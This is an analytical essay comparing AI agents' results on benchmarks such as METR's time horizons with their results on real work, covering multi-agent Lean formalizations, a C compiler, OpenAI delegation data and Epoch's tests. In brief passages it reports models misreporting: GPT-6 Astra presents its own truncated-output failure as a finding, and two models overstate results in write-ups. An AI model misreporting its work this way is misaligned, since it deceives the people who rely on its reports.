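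Cotra's argument and METR's rule for choosing long tasks can both be right, though they seem to conflict. METR leaves out easily divisible work because each fix may make sense only in light of earlier attempts. Its rule is about which tasks are a fair measure of length, while Cotra's claim is about how common tasks that are hard to divide are once a project takes months. If both are right, horizons of more than a few weeks would matter less than how well agents can plan and hand over work. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it, rather than how long one person would need alone.

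The compiler project included both kinds of work. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was effectively one giant test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. Whether work can be divided therefore depends partly on the tools, and in this case a person had to find the right one.

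Human collaborations have a similar limit. According to Quanta Magazine, when Gowers proposed the first Polymath project, the mathematician Terence Tao advised looking for problems that could be split into simpler ones for people to work on in parallel. Tao also thought organising and checking the contributions might be the hardest part.

A simple calculation shows how much the checking matters. Suppose a project has n pieces and an agent gets each one right with probability p. A check accepts all correct work but also lets through a share m of the wrong work. If agents retry each piece until the check accepts it, the chance that the whole project is right is

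[p / (p + (1 − p)m)]ⁿ

If a project has 50 pieces and agents have a 50% chance of getting each one right, agents with no check (m = 1) would get everything right about once in 10¹⁵ projects. A check that misses 10% of the wrong work raises the chance to 0.9%, and one that misses 1% raises it to 61%. A perfect check stops errors from adding up, even though the model is no better at any single piece, so the project always succeeds, after about 100 attempts across all the pieces.

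The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. But in METR's repeated runs, models often failed a given task every time, and some pieces are impossible because the plan is wrong. Retrying is useless in those cases, and someone has to divide the work differently.

### Learning on the job

Models may also fail at long work because they do not keep learning once they are in use. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing since about the middle of 2025 that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. A person who spends a week on the reminder program will be better at fixing the next fault in it. A model's parameters do not change during that week, so it can benefit only from what is in its notes. Notes can easily include the fact that the clocks change twice a year, but they are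 less likely to capture a feel for which parts of the program tend to break.

Developers could in principle keep training a model as it works. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network has already learned. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the problem "totally curable". Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have an interest in being optimistic.

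The table compares this explanation with two others.

| | Missing process records | Poor state-tracking | No learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a model falls behind people | From the start, on kinds of work that few people have documented | When the history outgrows the context window | Gradually, as people gain experience in one job |
| What should help most | Training on records of such work, or practice at it | Better notes, task lists and checks, with the same model | Training on the model's own recent work |
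| What should help little | Longer notes | Records of other people's projects | Records of other people's projects |

If the main problem is that training data lacks records of how work gets done, a model trained on enough such records should start a project as capable as an experienced person who is new to it. But if the main problem is that models don't learn as they work, even that model should fall further behind its human colleagues the longer they stay on the project. METR's time horizons would not capture most of this disadvantage, because METR compares models with newcomers to a project rather than with staff who already know it.

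A good test would be to give agents and people thirty related tasks in the same codebase, letting some agents keep their notes between tasks while others start afresh. If the agents with notes improved as quickly as the people, the lack of learning would matter little in practice.

In November 2026, Patel greatly shortened the forecast that went with this view. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

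Patel still thinks that missing abilities hold back today's models. Eleven days after the essay, Patel again called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The revision therefore mainly changes how soon Patel expects models to gain those abilities. It relies heavily on progress in areas where a computer can check the results, which include the most impressive long projects of 2026.

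### Three long projects of 2026

The three projects below would each take a person far longer than a working week. They differ in how much state-tracking and planning people did for the agents.

| Project | Who divided the work | What checked each step | Finished human work to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, two weeks | The agents, with tests designed by Carlini | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Existing compilers, but no internet access |
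| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, 11 days | The agents, with occasional priorities from a researcher | Lean, and agents who reviewed each statement | Published proofs from the 1990s |
| Classification of finite simple groups in Lean, 24 days | Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial plan and directed them | Lean | About 15,000 published pages, with some errors |

The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000 to produce. It passes 99% of most test suites and can build Linux for three kinds of processor. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and the compiler Claude Opus 4.5 wrote could not compile any large real program, so the better model mattered as well as the scaffold.

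The project also showed the limits of notes and tests. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke parts that had worked. To start on one kind of processor, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version of over 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces are also less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review by Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, who was generally impressed. He concluded, among other things, that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates writing code. These are the parts of a project that depend most on someone understanding the whole.

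The Fermat project is the best evidence that state-tracking can be the bottleneck. Agents had some early success, but Anthropic reports that they quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind a platform called Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated work. After the team switched to Prove2Me, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days in August 2026. The platform also made Lean faster and let agents search for earlier results, so better tracking may not be the only reason they succeeded. But the project went from failure to success without needing a new collection of process records.

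Prove2Me stores each theorem as a card in a graph, linked to the smaller theorems its proof uses. An agent can prove a theorem assuming the smaller ones are true, while other agents work on those. The graph shows which theorems are still open, so no agent has to remember the rest of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which ended with 29,511 theorems. People commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

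Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't show in advance whether a statement is worth trying to prove. Other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last morning, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewer had argued that one case held instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. The agents could evidently repair a plan as well as follow one. On day 9, they found a false statement, corrected it and finished that whole branch of the proof in under three hours.

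The agents were much worse at judging how much work remained. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem, which they finished that evening. One agent estimated that a step would take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes. Another labelled a lemma as a few days' work, though it depended on a result that the project's own estimate put at months. These mistakes did little harm because the graph showed the agents which pieces were still open. They could do much more harm on a project with a deadline and no such graph.

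The agents also had patchy knowledge of each other's work. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Lean accepts this repetition, but it would make ordinary software hard to maintain.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They used about 2 billion output tokens, a third of the original total. A specialised platform is therefore not essential for a newer model, but the agents still needed a shared record outside the context window. They also had an easier problem, because the team gave them 47 lemmas proved in the earlier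 run and 59 intermediate milestones as well as the final theorem.

The clear hierarchy probably helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and replies. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge. This supports a modest version of Cotra's argument, that agents can complete large projects when the pieces are clearly separated.

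Both runs had a finished human product to follow. The Lean proof follows a 1990s account of Wiles's argument, which lists the main theorems and shows how they depend on each other. For this kind of project, a finished product also supplies much of the plan. The account omits Wiles's year of failed repairs, but the agents didn't need to repeat them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to put the theorem into Lean, thinks the result shows a great deal about what such translation can now do but nothing about mathematics.

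Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is a much larger job of the same kind. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. Accounts differ on who divided the work. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) credits Axiom's AI system with splitting it into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. But *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents an initial blueprint that they gave to the agents. People evidently supplied at least a starting plan, so the project is weaker evidence than the Fermat run that agents can plan for themselves.

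It is better evidence that agents can cope when the human product is wrong. The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published arguments. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a key claim fails for one group. According to 虎嗅网, the system worked with two experts in the field and used a theory from 1976 to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. The published pages didn't show how to do this, although the experts were there to help.

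Original research has no finished proof to follow. Anthropic draws this contrast between the Fermat project and recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. Another example is the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which OpenAI's models proved in October 2026. Lean can check such a proof once it exists, but nobody can reliably list the milestones beforehand, and a lemma may be true and still be useless. An agent that has spent three days on one approach can't look up whether a fourth day is worthwhile.

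The local smoothing proof shows that models can reach a major result without an existing human proof to follow. It is weaker evidence that they can keep track of a project for days, because a new proof may depend on one good idea that an agent finds in a short attempt after many other attempts have failed.

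## Test tasks compared with real work

The agents that translated published proofs into Lean had a precise goal and a computer to check every step. Most paid work has neither, and agents do much worse at it than their results on test tasks would suggest. People also document this work least, so the lack of records could explain the failures, but so could several other differences between real work and test tasks.

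### Messy tasks

METR examined the difference in its first study of time horizons, in March 2025. The team scored the tasks that take a person a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features common in hard real work and rare in tests. They include whether a task is novel, whether it limits some resource, and whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the study, draws attention to five broader differences that METR itself had listed:

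- A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended answers and value judgements.
- No task involves working with or competing against other agents.
- Few tasks require the agent to make good use of a scarce resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do. The figure describes models from early 2025 and before, whose horizons were still under an hour, and it may partly reflect length if the messier tasks tended to be longer. In another respect, it overstates how well those models would do in ordinary jobs, because METR had confirmed that a person could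 complete every task from the instructions provided, and ordinary jobs come with no such assurance.

Success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, and METR found no plateau on the messier ones. This is evidence against a barrier that applies only to realistic work, at least for the short tasks that models could do at the time. METR did not rule out a much slower trend on the full range of a software engineer's work.

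Witkin also points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Models have probably trained on some of these solutions, which Witkin treats as a flaw that inflates the results. Because a public solution is a finished product, these tasks could also be used to test how much finished products help models with long work. If models did no better on long tasks with public solutions than on equally long tasks without them, finished products would seem to help little.

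### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

By 2026, AI companies could measure how well agents did the work that their own staff gave them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes one method. A classifier, itself an AI agent, reviews the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents and estimates how long each would have taken a person and whether the coding agent succeeded. The analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

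OpenAI updated the figures on 18 November in a second report with the same main title. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

These two bands give a rough estimate of the time horizon on OpenAI's own work. Their midpoints are about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, roughly double. In October the odds of success were 0.85 in the first band and 0.54 in the second, so doubling the task length multiplied the odds by 0.63. On a curve like METR's, that puts a 50% chance of success at about 2 hours 13 minutes.

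| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October horizon is close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. But on METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was by then about a working week, roughly 18 times as long. The 50% horizon also grew more slowly on OpenAI's work, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

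The estimates in the 80% row are much less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data. If October's success rate in the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been about 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate understates progress if they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. For this reason, OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

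Success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% when they wrote code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. Some of that difference may come from task length, since checking a training run can be quick.

In OpenAI's September data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. But staff said that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold troubleshooting office hours saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns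 debugging, which Newman thought models could not learn from finished code.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam set such company data against METR's trend on 21 November 2026. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.
2. Convert the score into the 80% time horizon that METR's chart would lead one to expect.
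3. Estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the company, using OpenAI's November report and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. (A model card is a developer's technical description of a model.)
4. Divide the expected horizon by the internal one.

For models matched in this way, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also calculated an expected horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's two bands imply 16 minutes, which is close to the 12-minute figure, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems reasonable.

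Naam concludes that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, would predict. The estimates in the table also show little growth at 80% reliability, but at 50% they show the horizon growing to 2.6 times its earlier length in seven months. A manager who wants to use an agent's work unchecked needs at least 80% reliability, but occasional success is enough to show that long tasks are not out of reach for models.

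An addendum to Naam's essay lists three objections from readers, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index. The scores in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* give some idea of how much this could matter. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, so the overall score may predict too long a horizon for software work. For Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 164 overall and 167 on software engineering, it may predict too short a horizon.

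Two points of ECI are unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings. If they did, the four points between GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would be worth ten doublings, making Astra's horizon about a thousand times as long as Sol's. An index made from benchmarks could still be misleading in a more basic way if benchmarks in general leave out what makes real work hard, but that would support Naam's main point.

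Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic's models were much better at real work, the most capable models might come closer to the forecasts than the ratios of 133 and 177 suggest. An Anthropic lead would do less to explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare models with results from the companies that made them.

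The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or for the cause of an effect that turns out to be noise. METR's collection has no such tasks, because a person had completed every task in it. Suppose that 15% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's bands were impossible. Agents would have succeeded on 54% of the possible tasks in the shorter band (46/85) and 41% in the longer one, and the implied 80% horizon would be 34 minutes rather than 16. If 25% were impossible, the horizon would be 58 minutes, and no agent could succeed on 80% of all the tasks.

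Impossible tasks could therefore plausibly account for a factor of two to four, which would leave a roughly 9- to 16-fold gap. Familiarity with a workplace might explain much of that. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers. On METR's own software, the agents' results were in line with the times of outside contractors, who were 5 to 18 times slower than staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a task it labels as one hour might count as 5 to 18 hours by METR's method.

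In this calculation, two ordinary factors are large enough to explain Naam's gap, though they may not be its actual cause. The share of impossible tasks is an invented figure, and the contractors worked on a small set of problems in one codebase. Still, anyone who attributes the whole gap to missing process records has to show that these two factors are small.

### Tests that involve judgement

OpenAI's figures cover whatever tasks its researchers happened to delegate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models fixed tasks from its own staff's work and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results from October for six models on five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as staff do.

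Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would automate a task only if a model met all of them. The work on every task would have been sent back if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean that models are 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may be the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but found it harder to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

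In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. In another case, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

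In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended work. The average also understates what they can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in November, which included newer versions of both leaders, met the employee standard.

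Epoch AI gave models a harder research problem in an October test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

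Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Although two questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen, these cases show that agents can do the practical work of a study and still reach conclusions that experts do not accept.

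METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test, based on a set of rated conceptual arguments, in a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

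### Four explanations for the failures

There are at least four possible reasons why agents do worse at real work than on test tasks. In the case of the reminder program, they would look like this:

- Missing process: the agent has seen plenty of working reminder programs but few people abandoning a wrong theory about one.
- No reliable check: developers had no automatic way to score this kind of work, so the model has had little practice at it.
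- Missing local context: a long-serving colleague remembers that the same fault appeared last spring, and the agent has no way to know that.
- Unclear instructions: the request says only "make reminders more reliable", and the customer cares about late ones and not about duplicates.

Of these, METR defined local context most carefully, as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, a package's maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs, or know the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

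The table shows how well each explanation fits the main results.

| Result | Missing process | No reliable check | Missing local context | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring 79%, serving code 25% | Poorly | Poorly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Success at troubleshooting internal systems | Poorly | Well | Poorly | Well |
| Cluttered chart despite many examples | Well | Well | Poorly | Possibly |
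| Failed runs presented as a finding | Well | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| Little success at inventing a training method | Well | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Below people at scoring arguments | Poorly | Well | Poorly | Possibly |
| No useful evaluation designs | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Sound engineering, rejected research | Well | Well | Possibly | Possibly |

The last two results do little to distinguish between the explanations. A researcher might reject an agent's study because the agent never learned how people abandon weak hypotheses, because nobody could score research automatically during training, or because the agent did not know what the researcher had already ruled out. METR's staff likewise know which evaluations they already have and which ideas they have tried, so an outside expert might also struggle to design an evaluation they would use.

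The interventions at OpenAI are just as ambiguous, because a person who steps in halfway through a task may be correcting a bad decision, supplying a fact about the company's systems or explaining what the original request meant. Sorting the interventions into these groups would be one of the easiest ways to compare the explanations, since OpenAI already has the records.

OpenAI's results by kind of work are more informative, and they do not fit well with the argument from missing process. Software has more public process records than any other field, while very little of the web shows people monitoring large training runs. If familiarity with the process decided the results, agents should have been better at writing serving code than at monitoring. Difficulty in checking the work does not explain the results well either, because tests can measure whether serving code is correct and fast.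 Serving code may simply be harder, or depend more on knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

Missing local context does not easily explain the troubleshooting results, however. OpenAI's infrastructure is private, so agents could not have learned its details from the web, yet staff say the agents are excellent at fixing problems with it. The agents can presumably read the code and error messages, which supply much of the context, and they can often test whether a repair worked. Private knowledge is much less of an obstacle to an agent when it is written down than when only a colleague knows it.

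Scoring philosophical arguments is a useful comparison because each judgement is short, so a model that does poorly cannot have lost track of a long project or failed to recover from a mistake made days earlier. The web also contains many reviews, replies and rebuttals that explain what is wrong with an argument. The more likely cause of poor scoring is that computers cannot reliably check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply. The human raters may also have standards that the instructions did not fully convey.

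Among these tasks, the attempt to invent a training method is the strongest evidence that models struggle because their training text leaves out the process of doing the work. The goal was clear, the models could measure their progress by running experiments, and they did not need to know how a particular company worked, so unclear instructions and missing local context are poor explanations for their difficulty. The models lacked a way to get from an open question to a working method, which research papers usually leave out. The newer models' partial success is consistent with this, since knowing about the finished method apparently did not give them everything they needed to make it work.

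Even this result has other explanations. The problem required an original idea, which some people never have even after reading many laboratory notebooks. Checking an answer also required expensive experiments, which could also explain the result.

GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot is a smaller but clearer example of what the argument predicts. People who have run many such tests have probably had a setting cut off the answers, and they learn to check for that before drawing conclusions. Published papers rarely describe this problem, because researchers fix the setting and report the second run. The model didn't need a colleague's memory or a clearer request to notice that more than a fifth of the answers were empty. But no error message showed that the experiment was faulty, so this is also the kind of silent error that Dokme and colleagues found agents rarely correct. Better practice at handling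 such errors might help as much as more records of people making them.

The effects of missing records and the lack of an automatic check are hard to separate because both tend to matter for the same tasks. If a computer can score the work, an agent's own attempts can make up for missing human records; otherwise, the developer depends on human records and has few of them. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for unusual kinds of work. Encyclopedia editing has years of public drafts and arguments but no automatic score, while a newly invented computer game has a score but no human records. If missing records are the main obstacle, models should be better at a week of encyclopedia editing than at a week-long campaign in the new game. If the lack of a check is the main obstacle, they should be better at the game after enough practice.
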